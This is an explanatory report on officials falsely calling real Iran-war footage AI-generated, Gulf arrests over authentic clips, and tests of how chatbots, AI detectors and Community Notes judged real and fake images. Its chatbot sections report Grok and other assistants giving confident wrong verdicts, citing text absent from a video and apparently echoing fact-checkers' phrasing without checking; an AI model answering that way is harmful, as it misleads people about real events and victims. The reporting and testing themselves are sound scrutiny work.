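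The pictures therefore prove that there were fires, but the crew's account is better evidence for the boats. Bryan-Low (2026) had reported on 11 March, citing Britain's maritime agency, that a sea drone struck another tanker off Oman on 1 March and killed a crew member. Trump didn't identify the footage he meant, and some AI clips of such boats may have been circulating. But he denied that the boats existed, which is a much broader claim than saying a particular clip was fake.

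The second false claim was about the rally for Mojtaba Khamenei. Trump said that images of "250,000" people were "totally AI generated" and that the event "never took place". AFP's journalists had reported thousands of people in Enghelab Square on 9 March, according to Dawn's *Thousands gather at Tehran’s Enghelab Square to pledge allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), and many news organisations had published photographs of the crowd. The New York Times had publicly defended its own photograph of the square four days before Trump spoke. It is unclear whether he got the idea from the accusations against that photograph.

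Trump had better grounds for questioning the number. A brief search by Reuters found no Western report giving the figure of 250,000. MIA's *Mass rallies in Iran pledge loyalty to new supreme leader* (2026) reports that Iranian state media spoke of hundreds of thousands, but at organised rallies across the country. He could fairly have said that nobody had verified the size of the Tehran crowd. He had also made this kind of claim before, saying in 2024 that AI had created a photograph of a crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit. ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit* reports that many other images and videos showed the same scene.

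Trump was right that pictures of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames were false. Iranian state media had claimed a successful strike on the ship. The US military denied it on 1 March, and Tuquero (2026), in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, found no credible report of a hit. Full Fact identified a widely shared picture of the burning carrier as AI-generated. Not all the false material was made with AI, though. One of the videos Tuquero checked was old footage that had been online since the 2025 war. Trump also accused Western news organisations of spreading the story in "close coordination" with Iran. He offered no evidence, and few Western outlets had picked up the story.

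The same post contained a fourth complaint, about a news report rather than a picture. According to CAFE (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing US officials, that an Iranian missile strike damaged five American refuelling planes at a base in Saudi Arabia. Trump called this "false reporting", but added that all the planes were in service except one, which would soon fly again. CBS News' *FCC chair threatens broadcast licenses amid Trump's criticism of Iran war coverage* records that a day earlier he had written that four of the five had "virtually no damage". He disputed how bad the damage was but implicitly accepted that the attack had happened. Yet the complaint appeared between those about the boats and the burning ships in a post about AI fakes, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the newspaper's report for another fake.

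### How one true accusation helps false ones

Anyone who looked up the carrier would have found fact-checkers agreeing with Trump. That is some reason to trust his other accusations, but a weak one, because the carrier pictures have no connection with the tankers at Basra. The fact-checks are evidence only of how carefully Trump makes accusations.

In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks it equally likely that Trump checks a picture before calling it fake and that he calls any picture he dislikes fake. His accusations are right 90% of the time if he checks and 50% if he doesn't, because half the pictures he dislikes happen to be fake. At first, the listener should give his next accusation a 70% chance of being right. Learning that the carrier pictures were fake raises this to about 76%, but also learning that the boats were real lowers it to about 61%, below the starting 70%.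 A true accusation therefore helps the speaker only with people who don't hear about the false ones.

It isn't clear that Trump's false claims were lies. They suited his message, since he wrote that the only battles Iran wins "are those that they create through AI". As commander-in-chief, he could have asked the Navy whether Iran had explosive boats, so an innocent mistake is less plausible from him than from an ordinary X user. There is no public record of what his advisers had told him about the boats or the rally.

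### The threats against news organisations

In the same post, Trump wrote that media outlets behind the carrier story should be charged with treason. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), which covers the government's pressure on broadcasters up to 25 November, mentions no treason charges, but it deals with the broadcasting regulator, not prosecutors.

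Brendan Carr, chairman of that regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had already warned on 14 March that broadcasters "running hoaxes and news distortions" about the war would lose their licences unless they changed course. Carr didn't mention AI. He was responding to Trump's attack on newspapers, which the FCC doesn't license. It licenses individual television stations, and Anna Gomez, its only Democratic member, pointed out that no licence was due for renewal until 2028.

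On 28 April the FCC ordered the eight stations owned by ABC to apply for renewal early, the first such order in over fifty years, according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group. The official reason was an investigation into possible discrimination, but observers suspected the real one was a joke about Trump's wife by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. In July Carr added that the review would consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech in which Trump repeated his claims of stolen elections. ABC sued in August. On 25 November a federal judge temporarily blocked the review, ruling that the FCC had violated ABC's right to free speech and writing that "this is not a close case". The FCC expects to win in the end.

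The dispute shows that Carr was willing to use licences against a broadcaster. None of the stated grounds involved war footage, so it isn't proof that anyone nearly lost a licence for showing real pictures of the war. Gomez called the chilling effect of the March threat "very real", but nobody has measured whether stations dropped stories about Iran because of it.

### The US military and the Lamerd video

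The US military's best-documented denial concerns Lamerd, a town in southern Iran that missiles struck on 28 February. Iranian officials said 21 people died. A month later, BBC Verify published an analysis of security camera footage of a missile exploding above a residential area. It had authenticated the footage and matched it to the location, and experts thought the weapon was probably a Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a new American type.

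On 31 March US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, called the accusation false. CENTCOM (2026) stated that US forces had launched no strikes within 30 miles of Lamerd that day. It also said that a PrSM is 13 feet long, while the missile in the video looked twice as long and resembled an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile. CENTCOM disputed what the video shows but didn't call it AI-generated, old or staged.

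Thomas, Sardarizadeh and Jalali (2026), of BBC Verify, then put the denial to six weapons experts, who all rejected it. A Hoveyzeh has wings and an external engine, and the experts could see neither. It also isn't known to explode in the air, whereas a PrSM does so to scatter metal fragments. Closely packed pockmarks on nearby walls fit the PrSM's design. The BBC also confirmed three separate strikes, and one analyst found it hard to believe that several Iranian missiles had failed over the same place at the same time.

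CENTCOM didn't explain how it had measured the missile. Motion blur can make a fast object look longer on camera. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second (a hypothetical speed) would travel four metres during an exposure of 1/250 of a second. That is about the length of a PrSM, so blur alone could double its apparent length. Blur could also hide wings, so the explosion in the air and the number of strikes are better evidence against CENTCOM's account than the missing wings.

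In April, The New York Times (2026) again identified PrSMs in a second analysis. *New US missile left wide path of death and destruction* (Frankel, 2026) reported in September that Airwars had mapped the damage and that six experts consulted by the Associated Press also blamed PrSMs. CENTCOM repeated its denial. According to Mathrubhumi, CENTCOM's commander had told Congress in May that the military was investigating only one American strike that killed civilians, the one on the school in Minab.

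Trump had also blamed Iran for the Minab strike. Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, declined to endorse the claim, The Intercept (2026) reports. The investigative group Bellingcat said the video of a missile hitting the compound next to the school "appears to contradict" Trump, according to Associated Press' *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school* (2026). By 11 March The New York Times had reported that the military's preliminary finding pointed to the United States. Trump's version had lost most of its credibility within days. But the Pentagon still hadn't accepted responsibility five months after the strike, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

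### Iranian and Israeli officials

The clearest Iranian example dates from before the war. On 2 January 2026, Ahmad Alamolhoda, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's representative in Razavi Khorasan province, alleged that footage and slogans from the recent protests were made with AI. Iran International's *Khamenei’s representative says protest videos and chants are AI-made* (2026) reports that he blamed Israeli media, among others. Some AI videos of the protests did exist, and Chopra describes one in which women smash a vehicle of the Basij, a pro-government militia. These fakes made his sweeping accusation sound better founded than it was, as also happened with Trump and the carrier.

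Alamolhoda spoke before the worst killings, so he can't have meant the mortuary pictures that journalists later verified. Once the government acknowledged thousands of deaths, it could hardly maintain that the unrest existed only on screens.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an Iranian official calling genuine footage of bomb damage AI-generated during the war itself. The nearest equivalent is the news agency Tasnim's article calling Netanyahu's café video fake. Tasnim is close to the Revolutionary Guards, but it isn't a government spokesman.

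Footage also doesn't seem to have contradicted any documented Israeli military denial from this war. The Israeli military told BBC Verify that it wasn't aware of any Israeli strikes in that part of Lamerd, and the evidence for an American missile supports this. Israel's foreign ministry did cast doubt on a real picture of a wounded civilian by comparing it to "Pallywood". That amounts to claiming the picture was staged, which a government could have done just as easily before AI images existed.

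### The Gulf states

Several Gulf governments could arrest people who shared real footage, so they didn't need to call it fake. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) describes sweeping bans on filming, sharing or commenting on Iran's missile and drone attacks on these countries. By June the authorities had arrested over 1,000 people in a war-related crackdown on expression, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). That total includes people who shared real footage, shared fakes or mourned Khamenei, so we can't tell from it how many were arrested over real footage.

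In mid-March the attorney general of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered the arrest of ten people for "misleading, fabricated content", although the investigation found that their videos included real footage of air defences at work, according to WAM's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026). *UAE arrests another 25 for posting misleading content online* reports that 12 of the 25 people arrested later had shared authentic clips of missiles and interceptions, with commentary and sound effects that prosecutors said would cause panic. Others allegedly shared fabricated or AI-generated clips.

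UAE officials admitted that some of the footage was real and prosecuted people over it anyway. They argued that such clips could expose the country's defences and help hostile accounts mislead people, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts*. The first concern is reasonable, since an attacker can learn from where an interceptor was launched or a missile fell. But the authorities called both real and invented clips "misleading", so someone who read only that the UAE had arrested 35 people over misleading videos could easily assume that all the videos were false.

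Kuwait went further and charged the journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin with spreading false information, among other offences. Amnesty reports that he had only reposted images of the war that international news organisations had already published. He spent 52 days in detention. In April a court acquitted him of one charge and suspended punishment on two others.

### Did the denials work?

No known survey measured whether people believed Trump about the boats or the rally. It is unknown whether his post changed anyone's mind, and experiments on other politicians' denials can't settle that.

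His accusations don't seem to have delayed reporting. Reuters published its evidence against them the same day, and news organisations kept counting damaged American bases. The New York Times found strikes on 14 military sites or air defence installations in the first weeks, and CNN found 16 damaged installations by about the end of April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). BBC Verify later reported at least 20 sites, more than the US had acknowledged, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*. In November the CBS programme *60 Minutes* counted at least 31, this time including diplomatic sites. The figures rose partly because of new attacks and different definitions. In response to one of the earlier reviews, a military spokesperson said damage assessments can be misleading but wouldn't give specifics. Restrictions on satellite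 images probably slowed this work more than any claim about AI.

CENTCOM's denial over Lamerd came after the first BBC report, so it can't have delayed that report. It may have helped the military avoid an investigation, since the military has no reason to investigate a strike it officially did not carry out. By May it had opened no investigation into Lamerd, though nobody has shown that the denial was the reason.

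The bans in the Gulf probably kept the most footage from the public. A worker at a Saudi petrochemical complex told Amnesty they had shared photographs of a strike there and deleted them almost immediately out of fear. Officials then searched the phones of everyone in the group. Meta restricted 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the UAE at the government's request, although it found their posts didn't break its rules. Amnesty expects the restrictions to make the harm from Iranian strikes harder to document.

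There is no record of any official losing a post or facing a penalty for calling real footage fake. Trump himself kept using AI material. *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026) reports that within hours of the *60 Minutes* broadcast he posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer, which had been on TikTok since April. People who shared genuine footage were sometimes punished severely. A man in Bahrain whom Amnesty calls Ali reposted a video of an Iranian attack on a US base on 28 February and removed it about three hours later. Police told him there had been a misunderstanding and released him after he signed a loyalty pledge. In April the government revoked his and a relative's nationality without charging either of them, and in May it sent both to another country.

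## How well did chatbots, detectors and crowd-written notes judge real footage?

Readers at home couldn't interview a tanker's crew to check Trump's claim about the boats, but they could ask a chatbot, upload a picture to an AI detector, or look for a Community Note under the post on X. Most tests of these tools measure how many fakes they miss. Fewer measure how often they reject real images, which matters more for the pictures from Minab and Tehran.

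### What chatbots got wrong

In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking. Just before publishing an article, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again once the article was online. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. In some of the 33, several chatbots got the same claim wrong.

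| Error before publication | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI-made or edited picture or video called real | 14 |
| Scene from a game or TV series called real | 2 |
| Real footage given the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 |
| False statement that wasn't about a picture | 6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini version in the trial, made the only false claim that a real video was AI-generated. The video showed a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, and people were sharing it with a false caption. Gemini gave the same wrong answer again after Full Fact had published its article.

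In most of their errors about the war, chatbots accepted false claims about images and video rather than rejecting real footage. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, gave a street name, and said the video matched one posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024.

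The table doesn't show that chatbots rarely call real footage fake. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so there is no error rate. It also chose claims it was already checking, and genuine footage mostly came up because somebody had given it a false caption. The chatbots therefore had few opportunities to reject a real picture with an accurate caption.

A wrong place or date can discredit a real picture as effectively as a claim that AI made it, as when Grok placed the Minab graves in Jakarta. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) describes an earlier case. In July 2025 an Associated Press photographer took pictures of Yazan Abu Ful, an emaciated two-year-old in Gaza City. US senator Bernie Sanders shared two of them after Netanyahu denied there was starvation in Gaza. In reply to a user, Grok misidentified the two photos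 as showing a hospital in Yemen in 2016, and people spread that answer on Facebook as a correction.

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had used a channel meant for software developers, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The point about links is serious, because a model that can't open a link can use only the text of the question. Google said that the Gemini versions were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Gemini could already find published fact-checks. In Full Fact's own trial, several chatbots that had been wrong gave correct answers after fact-checks were published.

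In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by giving newer models the image itself and nothing to look up. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects, then asked eight general-purpose models whether each was real. On average, the models wrongly rejected 5.6% of the genuine photographs. GPT-5.6 rejected 1.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.6%, while MiniMax-M3 rejected the most, at 16.6%. The eight models also missed about half of the fakes, so their low error rate on genuine photographs comes partly from a tendency to call images real.

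Grok wasn't among the eight. Over 450 of the genuine photographs came from the websites of three broadcasters, so most were probably sharper than a picture smuggled out of Iran during the blackout. Within those limits, the test suggests that a leading chatbot in late 2026 seldom mistakes a good press photograph for AI. That looks like progress since June 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. ChatGPT labelled it fake when users submitted it, and Hany Farid's team then authenticated it, according to NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

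### Why chatbots can be wrong and sound sure

The most detailed record of a chatbot contradicting itself about a war video comes from the previous war. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, examines Grok's posts on X from 12 to 15 June 2025. About 130,000 of them concerned the conflict, and nearly half of those dealt with verification and misinformation.

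One AI-generated video of a ruined airport had 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other replies placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. In some replies, Grok cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as visible in the video, but the only writing in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

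A chatbot converts a picture and the question about it into numbers, then generates words that are likely to follow, whereas a reverse image search looks for copies of the picture. The wording of the question therefore affects the chatbot's answer. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question. Factnameh gave the example of a silent AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. When asked about it in English, Grok described real Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza.

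A chatbot has less text to draw on when an event is new. "A crowd in front of a ruined school" fits both Minab and Peshawar, but people had been writing about Peshawar for over eleven years, and on the day of the Minab strike there were only a few hours of reports. This may be why Grok so often gave new footage an old location, although nobody outside xAI, which makes Grok, has traced how it arrived at a particular answer.

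Accurate news can mislead a chatbot too. When users asked about an AI video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called it real on the basis of correct reports by CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. Those reports made such a scene plausible, but they weren't about that video. In another case, described by Yu and colleagues, the model Kimi-K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly because it had information that the real sign survived. The same kind of reasoning could lead a chatbot to reject a genuine photograph of something nobody has reported yet, and the first pictures out of a country with no internet often show such events.

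Chatbots also repeat what other users have written. Grok's false verdict on Netanyahu's café video relied on the post that made the accusation. In the airport case, a Community Note was visible by 2.39 p.m. Grok began citing it a minute later and did so 67 times in all. Its answers became more accurate because the note was right, not because it had examined the video better. A wrong note could presumably spread in the same way.

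A chatbot's answer can be wrong even when it includes a link. Atkinson cites a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in March 2025, in which Grok-3's search cited news sources incorrectly 94% of the time. Grok-3 is now old, but Grok's link to an NBC report in the Peshawar case was no better. A chatbot can link to a page on the right topic without having drawn its answer from that page. Adam Berry, a professor of data science in Sydney, suspects that Grok may reproduce fact-checkers' stock phrases without doing the checking. If he is right, that would explain why its wrong answers sound so much like fact-checkers' verdicts.

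This suggests that chatbots should do better once someone else has published a fact-check, and there is some evidence that they do. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, which ASL19 runs. Mentions rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 the day after, and reached 560 by 8 April, in 17 languages. Many of those replies correctly placed the Minab footage. But ASL19 counted mentions, not correct answers, and it has an interest in showing that its work reaches people.

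Tests with written claims suggest the same thing. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a Stanford study in which leading models did badly at fact-checking even with web search, but much better when given well-chosen evidence. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Those stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so most had been around long enough for someone to publish a correction, unlike a video that a viewer asks about ten minutes after a strike.

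### What AI detectors do with real photographs

An AI detector scores each picture and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also causes more false alarms, where the detector labels a real photograph AI-generated.

NewsGuard ran the test most closely related to the war. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic images related to the war, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, through five commercial detectors. ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Altogether, the detectors gave 10 false alarms in 75 results, or 13%.

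Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools reliably. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. Hive got all 15 right but, according to NewsGuard, wrongly flagged Netanyahu's café video. NewsGuard suspects that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

NewsGuard then asked AI tools to improve the lighting in the same 15 pictures and blur unimportant parts of the background. ScamAI flagged 93% of these versions, AI or Not 87%, ZeroGPT 80%, and Hive and Sightengine 27% each. As with the sharpened picture of the US pilot, AI had altered the files, so flagging them wasn't clearly an error. ScamAI's co-founder said the company's model is meant to flag any AI filter, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that are wholly AI-made or heavily edited. A user who sees only "AI-generated" can't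 tell whether the tool means that AI made the whole image or only edited a real one.

The more cautious tools missed more altered pictures. When NewsGuard used AI to change what the pictures showed, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship, AI or Not caught all 15 alterations and Sightengine only five. (NewsGuard's figures for Hive conflict, giving both nine pictures and 73%, which would be eleven.) *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), a New York Times test of more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in over 1,000 scans, found a similar pattern. The tools recognised real images better than fakes, and most of them missed AI edits to real photographs. The newspaper gives no percentages, but its result is a reason not to assume that every detector is as likely as ScamAI to call real images fake.

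### What compression does to a detector

The makers of ZeroGPT and AI or Not blamed the tools' false alarms partly on resizing, compression and low image quality, and independent research supports that explanation. Many detectors look for faint, fine-grained patterns that image generators leave behind, and compression can erase those patterns from a fake. It also makes real pictures smoother or blockier, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI. Depending on the detector, a shared copy can therefore lead to a missed fake or a false alarm about a real picture.

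- *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors and tested them on 2,000 images. They made 66 false alarms and missed 40 fakes. The images they got wrong had typically been squeezed to 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the rest.
- Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, put images through eight different compression histories. For a third of the images, the score crossed the detector's threshold under at least one of them.
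- Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that one type of detector raised false alarms on 13 to 40% of degraded photographs unless its training had included blurred real ones. With such training, false alarms stayed near the intended 5%.
- *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set detectors to flag 5% of real video clips, then re-encoded and resized the clips. For one detector, false alarms on one collection rose to 65%, while on two other collections they fell.

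These are laboratory results, mostly from research software and not the products NewsGuard tested, but they show that a detector's advertised accuracy may not apply to the copy of a photograph downloaded from Telegram. Pandey's result is the encouraging one because it suggests that better training can prevent some of the false alarms.

Video is even harder to judge. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 research detectors on 10,000 clips, including war footage, after simulating the effects of reposting across platforms. When they set each detector to flag no more than 1% of real clips, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. On fresh files, a detector called WaveRep rated a fake clip as more suspicious than a real one 93% of the time. After five re-encodings, this fell to about half, no better than chance.

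Ordinary camera faults also caused false alarms. Liu and colleagues included real clips in which the autofocus shifts back and forth, fast objects look skewed, or darkness makes the picture grainy. The detector D3, which looks at how a video changes from frame to frame, flagged these clips at a rate 39 percentage points higher than other real clips. Phone footage of an air strike at night is likely to have several of these faults at once.

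Some detectors make the opposite error and accept fakes as real. At their normal settings, most of the detectors in the study that are built on vision-language models accepted nearly everything, and the two strongest of them caught even fewer fakes among scenes of war, crime and disaster. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated sharing on social media and found that the proportion of fakes caught by specially trained models fell from 46% to 1.4%. A verdict of "real" from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that a video processed in this way is real.

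### How many flagged clips are real

A detector's warning, like the garbled writing on the blanket from Gaza, is more likely to indicate a fake when fakes are common. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips. It flags 180 fakes and 80 real clips, so 31% of the flagged clips are real. If only 20 of the clips were fake, it would flag 18 fakes and 98 real clips, and 84% of the flagged clips would be real.

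In the first case the detector's other verdict is much more reliable. Of the 740 clips it doesn't flag, only 20 are fake.

To show how much the choice of tool matters, this table applies the error rates Yu and colleagues measured on still images to the same mixture of 200 fakes and 800 real items.

| Tool | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 180 | 80 | 31% |
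| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 120 | 13 | about 10% |
| Average of ten visual detectors | 55 | 93 | 63% |

The average visual detector, a program that judges the image alone and gives no explanation, would be wrong about most of the images it flagged as fake. The ten programs varied widely, wrongly flagging between 1.7% and 26.5% of genuine photographs. The fakes in this test were also unusually hard to detect, and all ten programs had done better on older collections.

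Gemini's result depends partly on what surrounds a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped screenshots of posts to the image alone, the general-purpose models caught fewer fakes, because cropping removed the captions and the watermarks of AI tools. The table uses the cropped versions. In both versions, the genuine photographs were ones that nobody had called fake. A real picture with a caption calling it AI would be a better test of what happened in March 2026.

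### What Community Notes can and can't show

A Community Note appears under a post only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. But X also releases the notes that never appear, so researchers can count all the notes.

Brookings searched this data and found over 5,000 notes that mentioned AI since the start of the war, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. Such notes made up about 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8% in the two months before the article, which is still a small part of the disputed content on X. Brookings warns that a mention doesn't prove that anyone used AI, and thinks some of the notes are probably cases of the liar's dividend.

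The count comes from a keyword list that can include irrelevant notes and miss relevant ones. The list includes "bot", so a note complaining about automated accounts would count. It also includes "palm", the name of an old Google model, so a correct note explaining that Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger was the edge of his palm could count as a reference to AI. The list leaves out Grok and the video generators Sora and Veo, and all its terms are English, so it would miss many notes in Persian, Arabic or Hebrew. The search also didn't require any mention of Iran, so some of the 5,000 notes may not concern the war.

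*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that 61% of notes on misleading AI-generated images mentioned AI, compared with 2 to 3% of notes on images with false captions or ordinary edits. A mention of AI is therefore a fairly good sign that a misleading image is AI-generated, although searching for such mentions misses about two fifths of the notes on AI-generated images. Some of the 2 to 3% may be false AI accusations, but a note can also mention AI for other reasons, such as to correct a chatbot's answer.

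No study seems to have counted the notes that wrongly call real footage AI-generated. The usual method can't count them because it relies on the notes to identify AI-generated posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), for example, classified a post as AI-generated if at least one note rated helpful referred to AI-generated content. Under that rule, a real video is counted as AI-generated if a note wrongly says it is and raters find the note helpful.

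Some notes were wrong, such as the one about Netanyahu's ring. The rating system offers some protection, because a note that only one political camp likes shouldn't become public. It works less well against mistakes that convince people on both sides, and Brookings notes that volunteers may lack the tools to assess AI content. To find out how often volunteers are wrong, someone would have to sample the notes that allege AI and verify the footage independently, as journalists did for the Minab graves.

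## What evidence is there that people trusted real footage less?

No published study seems to have measured whether the war made people trust real footage less. The best test would have been to ask a group of people to judge genuine war footage before 28 February 2026 and again a few weeks later. Researchers would also have needed a comparison group that saw little of the war, because trust may have been falling anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who followed the war online went from believing 70% of genuine clips to believing 60%, while people who ignored it went from 70% to 65%. The war could then explain about half of the ten-point fall.

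An experiment during the war could have tested the narrower question of whether a false AI accusation made people less likely to believe a genuine clip. Researchers could have shown everyone the same clip and added the accusation for a randomly chosen half. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on footage from Iran either. The existing evidence comes from comments and individual cases, a year of records from an online forum, and experiments on other subjects.

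### Discernment and general scepticism

If people believe less of what they see, they may have become better at spotting fakes, or they may doubt everything more. Discernment is how well people tell real from fake, as distinct from how readily they believe anything. A simple measure of it is the percentage of real clips people believe minus the percentage of fakes they believe.

In an invented example, viewers believe 80% of real clips and 50% of fakes before a war, and 65% of real clips and 35% of fakes during it. Their discernment, the gap between those rates, is 30 points both times, so they are no better at telling real clips from fakes. But their belief in real clips has dropped by 15 points. A study that tested them only on fakes would miss that drop and show an improvement, because they reject 65% of fakes during the war, up from 50%.

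Such a change could leave people better or worse informed, depending on how many fakes they come across. This table shows how many of 1,000 clips these viewers would judge correctly.

| Clips in the feed | Correct before | Correct during |
|---|---|---|
| 900 real, 100 fake | 770 | 650 |
| 500 real, 500 fake | 650 | 650 |
| 100 real, 900 fake | 530 | 650 |

The last column stays the same because the viewers now judge 65% of real clips and 65% of fakes correctly. Becoming more sceptical in this way would make people who get their pictures mainly from news agencies, where fakes are rare, judge fewer clips correctly, though it might help people who follow anonymous accounts full of AI clips.

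### Evidence from the war itself

Online comments dismissing real footage are the evidence that commentators cite most readily, but they are also the weakest. Manara Magazine's *Seeing Isn't Believing* describes "myriad observers" dismissing genuine footage of Iranian missile strikes on Tel Aviv as AI-generated, and concludes that the public now feels it must treat everything as suspect. Its only source for the dismissals is one Reddit post. The post shows that some commenters rejected real footage, but they, like the people who replied to Netanyahu's videos, aren't a representative sample of the whole audience.

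Alimardani and Rigot present better-documented cases, including the Minab graves, as signs of what shirin anlen of WITNESS calls "ambient uncertainty". They chose these cases because somebody had doubted a real picture or person, so the cases can't show how common such doubts were. The 5,000 or so Community Notes that mentioned AI can't show this either, because they record how much people talked about AI, not what they believed.

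The closest thing to a measurement over time comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members try to judge whether pictures and clips are real. Some people test the others by posting items whose origin they already know. They send the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a summary of what the commenters thought. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) analysed the forum's activity from May 2025 to April 2026, which includes the heavy fighting.

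Elmas could compare the forum's verdict with the known answer for 285 test posts, and the forum judged 72% of them correctly. It called 55 of the 166 real posts (33%) AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI posts (20%). The odds that it would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to get better at catching AI posts, but that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Much as in the invented example, suspicion grew with no clear gain in discernment.

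It is much less clear that the war contributed to the rising suspicion. The bot's summary can be read as a score from 0 (everyone thinks an item is real) to 100 (everyone thinks it is AI). Real posts averaged 37 over the year. They reached between 46 and 51 in February and March 2026, when the war began, but also in November 2025, three months before the first strikes. Elmas links the suspicion to the spread of AI content in general.

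The forum also averaged only about 14 usable real posts a month, so a few odd photographs could shift a monthly score. People who want to test others probably pick real pictures that look fake, and they may have got better at it. The members changed over the year, and the posts weren't specifically about war.

About 70% of the reasoning people gave in the comments for their verdicts concerned things they could see or hear in the item itself, such as lighting, anatomy or odd behaviour. Only 4% involved tracing the item to its source.

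### How often people call real pictures AI

People mistake many real videos for AI even when nobody has called the videos fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made clips without sound. The clips showed film scenes, historical footage and natural landscapes. Participants called 36% of the real clips AI, including about 52% of the real landscapes.

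Across all the clips, participants leaned slightly towards answering "real". Half the clips were AI, and participants recognised only about 57% of those, so they must have answered "AI" about 47% of the time. These averages don't support the three researchers' conclusion that people are generally biased towards assuming that a video is AI. The bias is more plausible for landscapes, where participants rejected over half of the genuine clips.

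In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group of people judged images of everyday life and another judged what the researchers call special scenarios. Both groups mistook about one in five real images for AI. When asked what they tended to choose if they couldn't decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other group said "AI". But their answers in the test had leaned towards "real". The everyday group called about 39% of the images AI and the other group about 30%, although about half the images seem to have been AI-made.

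The participants may seldom have been undecided, or they may have thought they were more suspicious than they were. Either way, the gap is a reason to be cautious about opinion polls, because someone who tells a pollster that you can't believe any video from Iran may still believe most of the ones they see.

| What people judged | Real items called AI | AI items called real |
|---|---|---|
| Short silent clips | 36% | 43% |
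| Images of everyday life | 20% | 42% |
| Images of special scenarios | 21% | 60% |
| Posts on the Reddit forum | 33% | 20% |

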